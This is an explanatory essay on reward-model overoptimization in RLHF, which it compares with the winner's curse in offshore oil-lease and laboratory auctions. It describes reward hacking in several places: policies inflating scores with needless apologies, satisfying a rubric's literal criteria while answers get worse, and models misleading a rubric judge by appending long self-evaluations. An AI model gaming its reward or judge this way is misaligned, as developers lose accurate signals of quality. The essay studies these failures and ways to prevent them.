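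Afrin and Shihab point out that mistakes in the measure of quality can make independent judges appear correlated, because each mistake enters every judge's calculated error. If independent judges have errors with variance 1 and the measure has an error with variance 0.5, the judges appear to have a correlation of one third. The remedy is to use two measures with unrelated errors, such as a check against known answers and a person's rating, and to calculate each of two judges' errors from a different measure. The measures' mistakes then no longer add to the covariance between the two judges.

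The average correlation can also hide a group of judges that fail together. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in such a group, the average correlation can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable. A developer should therefore check the correlation between each pair of judges, then run best-of-n with the whole panel and with its best member to see which selects better outputs.

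## Training a policy against the reward

Best-of-n can return only answers that the original model already writes. Suppose a reward model overrates apologies, and 2 percent of a language model's answers contain a needless one. A sample of 16 answers includes at least one such apology 28 percent of the time, so best-of-16 can't return them more often than that. Policy optimization can exceed this limit because each round of training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the next round samples from the changed model. The share of answers with needless apologies can therefore climb toward 100 percent. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores, the policy kept producing them, and training collapsed.

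### Why old corrections stop fitting

Suppose an apology adds 2 points to an answer's score without making the answer better. If 2 percent of the original model's answers contain an apology, they are overrated by 0.04 on average, and a developer can correct their average score by subtracting 0.04. If training raises the share to 90 percent, the average overestimate becomes 1.8, and the old correction removes almost none of it, even though the reward model hasn't changed. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls such errors "decision-dependent", because optimization changes the outputs and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate.

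Training also favors a different kind of error than best-of-n does. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias, for example toward long or flattering answers, plus random noise. It defines reward hacking as training that increases the average bias. Best-of-n picks the single highest score, which both bias and noise can raise. Training uses many thousands of scores, so random noise should mostly cancel out, while any feature that reliably raises the score becomes more common. The auction winner's problem is mainly noise, so it resembles best-of-n more closely than training.

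*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on ordinary outputs and its accuracy on the trained policy's outputs. Measuring this gap requires new judgments of the policy's outputs.

### Bidding against a better-informed neighbor

Oil companies faced a related problem when bidding on drainage tracts, which lie next to a known deposit. The company that owns the neighboring tract has drilled there, while outsiders have only seismic surveys and what they can observe of the neighbor's production. An outsider that wins such a tract may have overestimated its value, since the neighbor knew more and didn't offer as much.

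Hendricks and Porter (1988), in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, studied 114 drainage tracts sold off Louisiana and Texas from 1959 to 1969. They checked how well the neighbors' bids and the outsiders' bids each predicted a tract's eventual value, before subtracting the winning bid. Together with public information such as the tract's size, the neighbors' bids accounted for 64 percent of the variation in value, and the outsiders' bids for 15 percent.

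If outsiders stayed away, the neighbor would only have to bid the government's minimum price, and an outsider could profit by offering slightly more. If outsiders bid predictably, the neighbor could bid just above them on every tract worth more than their bid and leave them the rest. In equilibrium, outsiders bid unpredictably and break even on average.

For example, suppose the neighbor knows a tract's exact value, outsiders consider any value from zero to $20 million equally likely, and there is no minimum price. The neighbor then bids half of the value. An outsider that wins with a bid of $5 million knows that the tract is worth less than $10 million, because the neighbor would otherwise have bid more. Such tracts are worth $5 million on average, so the outsider breaks even on average. The neighbor wins half of the tracts and makes an average profit of $6.7 million on each one it wins.

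Hendricks and Porter (1993), in *Bidding behaviour in OCS drainage auctions*, later extended the profit figures to sales through 1973:

| Winner | Tracts | Average net profit ($ million, 1972 prices) |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 75 | 5.03 |
| Outsider, where a neighbor also bid | 37 | 1.91 |
| Outsider, where no neighbor bid | 12 | −1.85 |
| All outsiders | 49 | 0.99 |

The outsiders' average has a standard error of 2.46, so it is consistent with the zero that theory predicts. The outsiders lost money on the tracts that no neighbor bid on, but these were only a quarter of their wins. A neighbor had also bid on each of the other tracts, which was a favorable sign of its value.

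The neighbors' large profits also depended on their competing only weakly with each other. In the 1988 study, 74 tracts had more than one neighboring company, but most of these tracts drew a bid from at most one neighbor. Hendricks and Porter concluded that neighbors probably coordinated their bids, which the government did not prohibit. If they had competed, most of the profit from their private information should have disappeared.

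Kagel describes laboratory auctions in which one bidder, the insider, knew the object's exact value and the others, the outsiders, knew that an insider was present. Inexperienced outsiders bid about as aggressively as beginners in auctions without an insider. Kagel and Levin had thought that this danger might be easier to grasp than the ordinary winner's curse, much as people know to be wary of used-car salesmen. When signals lay within $6 of the true value, inexperienced outsiders lost an average of $1.68 per win with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. Very experienced outsiders avoided losses. In auctions with seven bidders and signals within $18 of the value, they made about $0.52 per win, compared with $3.24 for insiders.

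A developer who relies on a reward model is in a position somewhat like the outsider's. The outsider should estimate a tract's value from the tracts that better-informed neighbors let go, rather than from the average of all tracts on offer. Likewise, the developer should judge the reward model on outputs that training has selected for high scores, rather than on its average performance across all outputs.

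The resemblance is limited, because the neighbor knows what the tracts are worth and keeps the good ones. Training uses no information about true quality and favors high scores whether or not they are deserved, so a policy can improve a great deal where the reward model is right. The outsider can also use past sales to judge roughly how much to bid on the next tract, because the neighbor can't change the geology. The developer's past measurements of the reward model's errors are a less reliable guide, because training produces kinds of output that were rare or absent when those measurements were made.

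### The geologists who raised their estimates

An anecdote about an oil company's staff comes closer to the problem of outputs that change. Kagel heard it from a friend in Houston who had been a geologist at a major oil company. The friend said a wide range of estimates was defensible for most tracts. The geologists loved to drill, and the company could drill only the tracts it won. When the bidding department cut its bids so far below the geologists' estimates that the company won very few auctions, the geologists raised their estimates.

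This is one secondhand story, with no figures, and it doesn't show how common the practice was. But if a company starts bidding 40 percent of its estimates instead of 80 percent, and its geologists double the estimates, the bids don't change. A markdown based on past estimates works only while the process that produces the estimates stays the same.

Training can defeat a correction in a similar way. Suppose a developer notices the apologies and subtracts 2 points for each one. Apologies no longer raise the score, but training will still favor any other feature that the reward model overrates. Unlike the geologists, who wanted to win tracts and changed their estimates of tracts that stayed the same, a policy can't change the score of a given output. Training optimizes the corrected scores as readily as the original ones, so a correction that is accurate for the new outputs would work.

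### The penalty on KL divergence

The usual safeguard is to keep the policy close to the original model, where the reward model's errors are better known. In the standard form, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets out, developers train the policy to maximize

average reward − *τ* × KL divergence from the original model.

The number *τ* sets the strength of the penalty. If *Q*(*x*) is the original probability of output *x* for a given prompt and *r*(*x*) is its score, the best policy gives it the probability

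*P*(*x*) = *Q*(*x*) · e^(*r*(*x*)/*τ*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any other policy, the objective is lower by *τ* times that policy's KL divergence from this one, so no policy can do better.

The table applies the formula to the earlier example of three outputs. Two are common and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is rare and has the highest score but a true quality of 0.4.

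| Penalty *τ* | Average proxy reward | Average true quality | Share of the worst output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 4% |
| 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 7% |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 23% |
| 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 69% |
| No penalty | 0.64 | 0.40 | 100% |

A penalty *τ* of about 0.03 gets most of the available improvement, while 0.005 makes the policy worse than the original model. The proxy reward is nearly the same at both settings, so developers can't use it to choose *τ*. Some developers adjust *τ* during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, but they still have to choose the target.

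The formula also shows that subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the trained policy, because the amount cancels out in *Z*. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling *τ*, so it keeps the policy closer to the original model. A proportional markdown therefore helps against overoptimization in training, although it makes no difference to best-of-n. It helps only by weakening the whole reward, including the good parts.

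In one respect, the formula affects old corrections less than the example of the apologies suggests. For a given prompt, it multiplies the probabilities of all outputs with the same score by the same factor, so the average quality of outputs at each score stays as it was in the original model. A markdown that was right at every score would therefore remain right.

In practice, the markdown can fail because the scores move outside the range that the developer measured. In the normal example, where quality and error each have variance 1, setting *τ* to 0.25 gives the policy an average score of 8 and an average quality of 4. Halving the score is still the correct markdown, but only about one in 130 million of the original model's outputs scores 8 or more, so no ordinary sample could have confirmed it. Real training also adjusts parameters that affect all outputs, rather than reweighting outputs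 one by one. A habit that raises scores on some prompts can therefore spread to others, and two outputs with the same score may become more likely by very different amounts.

### How the proxy can rise without limit

Kwa and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence from the original model does not guarantee that a policy is safe from errors in the reward if those errors have heavy tails. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If true quality has light tails, these policies are no better than the original model.

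The proof moves a little probability to outputs with enormous scores. Suppose the share of the original model's outputs that score above *t* is 1/*t*³, a heavy tail. One output in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1 percent of the time raises the average score by at least 10, and its KL divergence is only about 0.15. Rarer outputs can give the same gain with less divergence. If the policy produces outputs that score above a million once in 100,000 times, the average score again rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. The other 99,999 outputs are as good or bad as before, so true quality hardly changes.

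This works because the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes an output. With heavy tails, scores grow faster than that logarithm, so the policy can always raise its average score a lot with little divergence by making rare, huge scores more likely. If scores were instead normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

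The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues thought ordinary training with a fixed *τ* would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. They were more worried about training that caps the divergence or holds it at a target. They also searched for text to which one open reward model gives extreme scores. If a policy produced their highest-scoring text 1 percent of the time, its KL divergence would be about 13, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. For that reward model, the search found no text that would give a large gain in reward for a small divergence, as in the proof, although a stronger search might.

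Limiting the range of scores prevents this failure because no output can then have an enormous score, but it can introduce a new error when the true values are extreme. For example, a trading system trained on limited scores has no incentive to make a very large gain larger or to keep a very large loss from growing.

But if quality has no upper limit, and the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, the policy's true quality rises without limit as *τ* shrinks. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the declines Gao and colleagues observed came from errors that depend on quality.

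The paper gives an example in which quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with a quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored without error. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still come almost entirely from middling outputs with large errors. Under extreme selection, average quality approaches 1, because high scores favor the upper end of the middling range. The paper incorrectly gives this limit as zero, but its conclusion that more selection eventually gains nothing still holds.

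### Penalizing rare outputs more heavily

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared divergence is the average of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) over the new policy's outputs, minus 1, while the KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio. If training makes an output a million times as likely, that output counts as about 14 in the KL average and as a million in the chi-squared average. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

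They start from the observation that designers usually pick a proxy that correlates with the real goal in ordinary conditions. In a traffic simulation with some self-driving cars, for instance, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short travel times as long as every car drives like a human. A policy trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved fast while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

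Let *ρ* be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the original policy, and measure both rewards in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − *ρ*²) × chi-squared divergence)) / *ρ*.

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a divergence of 4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375. If the same proxy gain takes a divergence of 9, the guaranteed minimum is −0.375, so the policy may be worse than the original. The bound marks down the proxy gain by more as the policy moves further from the original. The developer can estimate every term in it from the policies' outputs and a sample of true rewards under the original policy. It requires no assumption about the shape of the errors.

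The form of the penalty also changes how strongly training responds to high scores. Under a KL penalty, an output's probability grows exponentially with its score. A chi-squared penalty makes it grow in proportion to how far the score exceeds a threshold, as in the InferenceTimePessimism method of Huang and colleagues.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in simulations and on a chatbot. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

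| Training | Traffic | Blood glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, on each action | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, on each action | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, on situations and actions | −1.25 | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared, on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | – |

For the chatbot, having a penalty mattered far more than which one. The chi-squared penalty beat the KL penalty by 0.13, but results under the KL penalty had a standard deviation of 0.27 between runs. The chi-squared penalty was steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which is useful to a developer who can't measure the true reward precisely. The "true" reward was the score of a larger reward model. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on it directly because they found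 that enough optimization could exploit it too.

The glucose results show a bigger difference, between penalizing changes in single actions and penalizing changes in the situations the policy reaches. In that simulation, the policy gives insulin to a diabetic patient, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin per dose barely changes any single action, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in single actions therefore failed to improve on the original policy. A chatbot that writes one answer per prompt has no later situations to reach, so the two penalties are the same and the table has no separate figures for it. The difference could matter for agents that take many steps.

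### When an accurate reward model is a slow teacher

A reward model can cause problems in training besides overrating outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a 2025 paper from Princeton, shows that a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can be worse for training a policy than one that makes many mistakes.

Policy optimization raises an output's probability according to how far its reward lies above the average. If all the outputs that the policy is likely to produce have nearly the same reward, the policy improves slowly, even if the reward ranks them correctly. The time needed for a given improvement provably grows at least in proportion to the variance of the rewards raised to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by 10.

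They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and used a strong reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the policy's own outputs and some between other models' outputs. They also compressed the true reward so that it ranked outputs in the same order but gave them closer scores. The table includes two of the five proxies, with all rewards on a common scale.

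| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's outputs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy trained on other outputs | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one proxy worked better than the true reward. Among the rewards tested, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass, and a measure that averaged variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, partly because the experimenters deliberately included an accurate reward with low variance.

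A faster start doesn't protect against overoptimization. With longer training, the true reward under the proxies leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Some proxies were accurate on other models' outputs but not on the policy's own. These trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, which is another reason to test a reward model on the policy's outputs.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of outputs, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, even if the scores are close together. The best reward model for training also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give one policy's outputs very different scores and another's nearly equal ones. A good reward model for best-of-n therefore may not be the best one for training.

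### Learned and checkable rewards in current training

Developers can avoid many of these problems when a program can check the result. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable where possible. A program gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing and leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit than a learned reward does. But the guide acknowledges that most open-ended helpfulness can't be checked this way, and says learned reward models are still useful there.

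The kind of reward used in current practice therefore depends mainly on the task. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that training with checkable rewards often focuses on mathematics and programming. For open-ended tasks, recent work has turned to rubrics. A language model usually judges whether an answer meets each criterion in the rubric, so the reward still depends heavily on a learned judge. We can't infer from this how much of any one company's training uses each kind of reward, and a single model may be trained with several kinds.

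Checkable rewards usually have a limited range, such as 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, so they can't rise without limit as the reward does in Kwa and colleagues' proof. They can still be wrong, because a program may pass every test and fail on inputs that the tests don't cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites reports of reward hacking under learned, checkable and rubric rewards. In one of the rubric cases, models misled the judge by adding long evaluations of their own answers.

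Overoptimization persists with newer methods and larger models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (April 2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes, and notes that it can appear before training has gone through its data once. *RubricArmor* (October 2026) cites new findings that policies learn to meet a rubric's literal criteria while their answers get worse overall. It proposes looking for faults in the rubric and repairing them before training begins.

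## Learning from results, and how long it took

Fixing a rubric before training works only for faults that someone has foreseen. The alternative is to go ahead, see which choices turn out badly, and adjust. Oil companies had plenty of time to do this. Offshore lease sales began in 1954 and the engineers' warning about the winner's curse appeared in 1971, so there are 17 years of bids before the warning and decades of bids after it.

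### How long a lease takes to reveal its value

A company that bought a wildcat tract in 1960 had until 1965 to start drilling. If the wells were dry, it knew within a few years that the tract was one of its worst purchases. If it found oil, it could wait decades to learn whether its good purchases had made up for the bad ones, because a lease can produce for as long as 50 years (Haile, Hendricks and Porter, 2010, *Recent U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Lease Bidding*). Of the leases sold from 1983 to 1987 that ever produced anything, half were still producing in 2006.

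The industry's total returns were just as slow to emerge. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen (1983), in *The Rate of Return Earned by Lessees under Cash Bonus Bidding*, reported that offshore leases had brought in $62.8 billion of revenue through 1980, and that companies had paid the government $41.3 billion in bids, royalties and rent. That left $21.5 billion for drilling, operating costs and profit. But the payments included bids for recent leases that had hardly begun to produce, so the remainder is a poor guide to what the companies would eventually earn. Mead's group calculated an average loss for leases sold from 1954 to 1969, and published it 14 years after the last of those sales.

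Companies could also adjust their bids by reasoning, without waiting for results. Gilley, Karels and Leone (1986), in *Uncertainty, Experience and the "Winner's Curse" in OCS Lease Bidding*, compared two regions that differed in how uncertain the tracts' values were. Where uncertainty was high, individual companies bid less on tracts that drew more bidders, other things being equal, as they might if they were correcting for the winner's curse. Gilley and colleagues found no such pattern in a sale where companies had bid before and already owned related tracts.

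Experience in an area makes estimates more accurate, and accurate estimates need less correcting. The experienced bidders could therefore have corrected less without having forgotten the correction, and we can't tell from the comparison whether experience taught anybody about the winner's curse. The result for uncertain tracts is also in some tension with the later estimates by Compiani and colleagues, in which companies bid more as the number of bidders rose from two to six.

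### The fall in bids after 1983

In 1982 dollars, the average high bid in the Gulf fell from $15.07 million in 1954–1982 to $0.97 million in 1983–2006, and the average number of bids per tract fell from 3.2 to 1.3. These declines don't by themselves show that the companies had learned from earlier results.

However, the government changed how it chose which tracts to offer in 1983. Until then, companies had nominated tracts, and the government had offered a selection, often of tracts that several companies had named. Under the new system, called area-wide leasing, it opened most of the Gulf at every sale. It had offered about 7,200 tracts in the previous 29 years and offered 242,000 in the next 24. Companies that liked different tracts no longer had to compete for the same few. The tracts were probably also less promising on average, because nobody had to nominate them and some were back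 on sale only because an earlier owner had never explored them.

Oil prices changed at about the same time. Bids reached a record in 1980–82, when companies expected oil prices to keep rising, but prices then fell. Haile and colleagues calculated the figures in the table, in millions of 1982 dollars, by valuing each tract's production at the price on the date of its sale.

| Sales | Tracts sold | Average winning bid | Average profit per tract |
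|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–72 | 1,527 | 9.54 | 1.60 |
| 1980–82 | 578 | 16.93 | −12.32 |
| 1983–87 | 3,480 | 2.73 | 6.25 |
| 1988–92 | 3,610 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 1993–97 | 4,754 | 0.48 | −0.37 |

The last figure is probably too low, because some of those tracts had not reached their peak output when the economists did the calculation.

The losses of 1980–82 are hard to reconcile with steady learning. A decade after the engineers' article, companies paid an average of $16.9 million for tracts that were worth $9.2 million after drilling costs, and they also owed royalties. But these losses don't prove that the companies suffered the winner's curse. If every company expected oil prices to rise, each would have overvalued every tract, including those it failed to win, and allowing for rivals' lower estimates would not have corrected the shared error.

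Profits in the following years are no better evidence of learning. From 1980 to 2002, deep-water tracts earned an average of $3.76 million each, while shallow-water tracts lost $1.64 million. Much of the deep-water profit seems to have gone to companies that already knew the area. In the 1988–92 sales, companies that owned a lease next to a deep-water tract made $8.3 million on each such tract they won. Where the neighbors didn't bid, the winners roughly broke even. This resembles the old drainage sales, in which neighbors profited from their own drilling records. Haile and colleagues also did not rule out that some neighbors coordinated their bids.

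The gap between the top two bids did not shrink as surveys improved, though better surveys might have been expected to bring companies' estimates together. The cost of analyzing a three-dimensional seismic survey of 50 square miles fell from $8 million in 1980 to less than $100,000 in 2000. Companies used such surveys for fewer than 5 percent of the wells drilled in the Gulf in 1989 and 80 percent in 1996. Before 1980, on tracts with at least two bids, the runner-up offered 44 percent less than the winner on average. The gap was 40 percent in 1983–87 and 48 percent in 1998–2002. It also rose from 40 to 48 percent on tracts with exactly two bids, so the smaller number of bidders doesn't explain the increase.

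The gap is only a rough guide to how much the estimates differed, because a company that expects no competition may offer little more than the minimum even for a tract it values highly. Still, nothing in these bids suggests that thirty years of results and much better data had brought the companies into agreement. Lower bids, higher profits and new technology came at the same time as other changes, so we can't tell from the records how much was due to bidders learning and how much to everything else that changed.

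### From bankruptcy to modest profits

Learning should be much easier in the laboratory, where the experimenter announces the object's value right after each auction. In the experiments that Kagel reviews, everyone also saw all the bids and all the private signals. Even so, beginners did badly. After two or three practice rounds, they lost an average of $2.57 in each of the first nine auctions, when theory predicted a profit of $1.90. About 41 percent of them went bankrupt, meaning that they used up their starting cash and had to stop bidding. (That is Kagel's overall figure. The bankruptcy rates of the eleven sessions, counted equally, average 34 percent.)

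People who came back for more sessions eventually made money, at first only when they had few rivals. Bidders who had already taken part in at least two sessions avoided losses in larger auctions too. With signals within $18 of the true value, they earned half the profit that theory predicts in auctions with four bidders, and a fifth in auctions with seven. They no longer made the worst mistakes but still bid far too much, given how their rivals bid.

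Robert Hansen and John Lott objected in 1991 that the beginners might not have been making a mistake. A bidder with almost no cash left can't lose much, so a high bid may be a worthwhile gamble. Kagel and Levin replied that nearly all their bidders had enough cash to make such gambles unprofitable. Barry Lind and Charles Plott then still found a winner's curse in auctions where bidders earned a steady income from a second activity, so that hardly anyone could go bankrupt.

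The lessons people learned were also narrow. Kagel and Levin report in an overview of their work that experience of sealed-bid auctions helped people in open ascending auctions, because cautious bidding helps in both. Experience of ascending auctions didn't help in sealed-bid ones, because bidders had learned to watch the prices at which rivals dropped out, and a sealed-bid auction doesn't show those prices.

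### Learning or leaving

Average profits can improve without anyone learning. Suppose six of ten bidders lose $4 per auction and the other four make $1, for an average loss of $2. If four of the losers leave and nobody changes their bids, the average loss falls to $0.67. Departures can also help the bidders who stay. In Kagel and Levin's earliest experiments, bankruptcies reduced the number of rivals, so the highest estimate was less inflated and survivors could move from losses to profits without changing their bidding strategy. Later experiments kept reserve bidders to replace those who went bankrupt.

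Casari, Ham and Kagel (2006), in *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects and Ability Effects in Common Value Auction Experiments*, tried to measure how much of the improvement came from learning. They invited students to two sessions a week apart, with six bidders in each auction. Average profit rose from −$2.47 in the first week to $0.75 in the second. But 37 percent of the students went bankrupt in the first week, and under the usual arrangements 40 percent of the students did not return for the second.

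The researchers studied the two kinds of departure separately. For bankruptcy, they gave some students more starting cash and small random lottery winnings. Among the students with the most cash, 20 percent went bankrupt, compared with 46 percent of those with the least. To study who came back, they withheld half of some students' earnings and a $20 fee until the end of the second session, and only 4 percent of this group failed to return.

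Earlier studies had probably underestimated learning within a session, because the worst bidders went bankrupt before they had time to improve. Women, for example, bid worse than men at first but caught up by the end of the first session if they had enough cash to keep going. Earlier studies had probably also overestimated learning between sessions, because the better bidders were more likely to return. This change in the mix of bidders mattered more between the two weeks than any change in individual bidding.

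Even after practice, students with below-average scores on college entrance tests still tended to overbid in the second week. Economics and business students also tended to overbid, compared with students of other subjects. Casari and colleagues could not detect the problem with dropouts in their data using the standard statistical corrections. They could see it only because they had randomly assigned the cash and the incentives to return.

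Overbidding may persist in a market even when bidders who lose money leave, because newcomers replace them and the people who choose to enter aren't a random sample. Casari and Cason (2016), in *Common Value Auctions with Voluntary and Qualified Entry*, let some participants choose whether to bid in auctions with higher stakes. Overbidding was more common among those who volunteered than among people assigned at random. Admitting only the participants who had earned the most so far reduced it only slightly.

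### Construction executives in the laboratory

A few hours in a laboratory may be too little time to learn, so Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989) also tested experienced bidders in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*. They recruited executives from Houston construction companies who had worked in the industry for more than 20 years on average. The lowest bid won, as when contractors compete for a job. The winner received the amount bid and paid the true cost, which nobody knew beforehand.

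Here the lowest estimate of the cost is usually too low, so a bidder has to correct for the winner's curse by adding to its estimate instead of subtracting from it.

The executives did no better than students. With four bidders, they lost an average of $1.01 per auction, when theory predicted a profit of $5.42. Students lost $0.37, when theory predicted a profit of $5.02. In both groups, about two thirds of the winning bids were too low to break even on average. The losses were small enough to be due to chance, but the shortfall from the prediction was large. The executives showed little sign of improving during the session. The comparison includes only one session with five executives, so we can't conclude much from it about the industry in general, but it does show that people with long careers in bidding can still suffer from the winner's curse.

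Dyer and colleagues wondered how these people had stayed in business. Dyer and Kagel (1996), in *Bidding in common value auctions*, looked for the answer in interviews with executives and industry data, and give three reasons:

- Contractors have ways to escape the consequences of a bid that was too low. The earlier study mentions renegotiation and change orders, which revise the work after the contract is signed.
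- They have learned ways of evaluating jobs in their own trade that keep them from bidding too low in the first place.
- Part of the difference between bids is real. A company with little other work may truly be able to do a job for less than a busy rival.

Of the three protections, the contractors learned only the evaluation methods, which rely on details that the laboratory left out. After the instructions, one executive asked, "What is my overhead at this time?" The other two would protect even a contractor who had never heard of the winner's curse. When costs differ between companies, the lowest bidder may have won because its costs were the lowest. Contractors were still not immune, since everyone the researchers interviewed knew of projects that had lost a lot of money.

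Dyer and colleagues concluded that people learn rules of thumb that work in a familiar market and may fail outside it. They expected the curse to be worst in new markets, in markets with high turnover, and where people bid too rarely to learn from experience.

### What bidders needed in order to learn

The people who improved had several advantages. They found out soon after each auction what the object was worth, they faced the same kind of auction again, and they lost their own money when they overbid. An oil company in the 1960s had stable rules and prices, but it waited years for the results of its bids. Kagel adds that staff often changed posts or companies before anyone knew how their bids had turned out. The geologists who raised their estimates to win more tracts got to drill, and the company paid for the dry wells.

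In 1996, the US communications regulator auctioned radio spectrum and let the winners pay over ten years. The winning bids came to $10.2 billion. Several winners then declared bankruptcy, and many others returned their spectrum. Casari and Cason report that the original winners kept less than 10 percent of the spectrum at the prices they had bid. Because the winners didn't have to pay at once, the government bore part of the losses from their mistakes, and the spectrum sat unused while courts dealt with the bankruptcies.

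### Retraining a reward model in rounds

Developers can get results much sooner. After training a policy, they can collect new judgments of its outputs, retrain the reward model on those judgments and train a policy again. This is called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Yuntao Bai and colleagues used it in 2022 because reward models were unreliable on high-scoring outputs, where they had little training data.

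Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested iterated RLHF over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their main reward model had 70 million. A gold scorer with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges, comparing pairs of outputs for 1,000 instructions in each round. The researchers varied which judgments, reward models and policies they carried from one round to the next.

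Retraining helped. In the first round, the true reward (the gold score) collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below zero. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence, and the proxy and gold scores were much closer. Each round brought a smaller gain than the last, and most methods improved little after the third.

Keeping all the old judgments and adding the new ones worked best, but by the last round this gave the reward model about four times as much data, which would help even if the old judgments had no special value. In a fairer comparison that held the amount of data constant, reward models trained only on the latest judgments did far better in the fourth round than in the first, so it matters that the judgments were about outputs from an optimized policy. Replacing some of the latest judgments with a sample of older ones worked slightly better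 still.

Keeping the old reward models instead of the old data, and averaging their scores or parameters with those of the newest model, was no better than using the newest model alone. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, however, combining the scores came close to the results from keeping all the data.

The choice of starting policy had the largest effect on how bad the results could get. Restarting from the original model each round was safest. A policy trained further from the latest round overoptimized in the second round and never recovered, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its outputs had become less varied, so later training had few different outputs to learn from. Starting partway between the two gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

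These results fit what the auctions suggest about learning. The gold scorer provided immediate feedback and applied the same standard every time. Going back to the original model kept the setting stable, since each reward model guided training from the same starting point. Retraining also penalized the reward model for misranking the outputs that had exploited it, which is its closest equivalent to a bidder losing its own money. The policy that had learned to exploit the old reward model kept the same behavior unless the researchers discarded it, so in that respect starting again is more like replacing a bankrupt bidder than teaching one.

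Overoptimization still occurred in every round, including the last. The proxy and gold scores diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from the outputs the gold scorer had judged. New judgments let the policy move further before the scores diverge, but more training can still take it past that point. The models were also small, and the gold scorer was right by definition. If people or a larger model make the judgments, retraining will also teach the reward model their faults, and more rounds won't correct them.

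### What labels on winners leave out

Which outputs the judges see also matters. Developers often draw several outputs, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with one of the others as a training example. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs.

The mathematics is simplest when the rejected output is a fresh draw from the original model. The best reward model then scores each output by the logarithm of how many times more likely it is to be the best of *N* than to be an ordinary draw. For an output at rank *u*, that ratio is the weight from the first section, *N* · *u*ᴺ⁻¹, so the learned score is (*N* − 1) log *u* plus a constant. This puts all outputs in the right order for any *N*. Changing *N* changes the distances between their scores and which pairs appear in the data.

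| Outputs compared (*N*) | Learned gap between the 90th and 50th percentiles | Pairs with both outputs below the median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 3.1% |
| 16 | 8.82 | 0.0008% |

A larger *N* makes the gaps wider, so the reward model can learn each one from fewer examples. But it also removes nearly all comparisons between mediocre outputs and poor ones. With *N* at 16, the data contain almost no direct evidence of how to rank the lower half. This can be a problem in the next round if the policy goes back to the original model, because half of that model's outputs are in that range.

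Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a larger *N* when judgments are scarce and a smaller one when generating outputs is the main expense. They also show that the gap the reward model learns between two outputs grows with the share of outputs that rank between them. A developer who needs the model to distinguish good answers from excellent ones should draw from a source that produces many answers in between.

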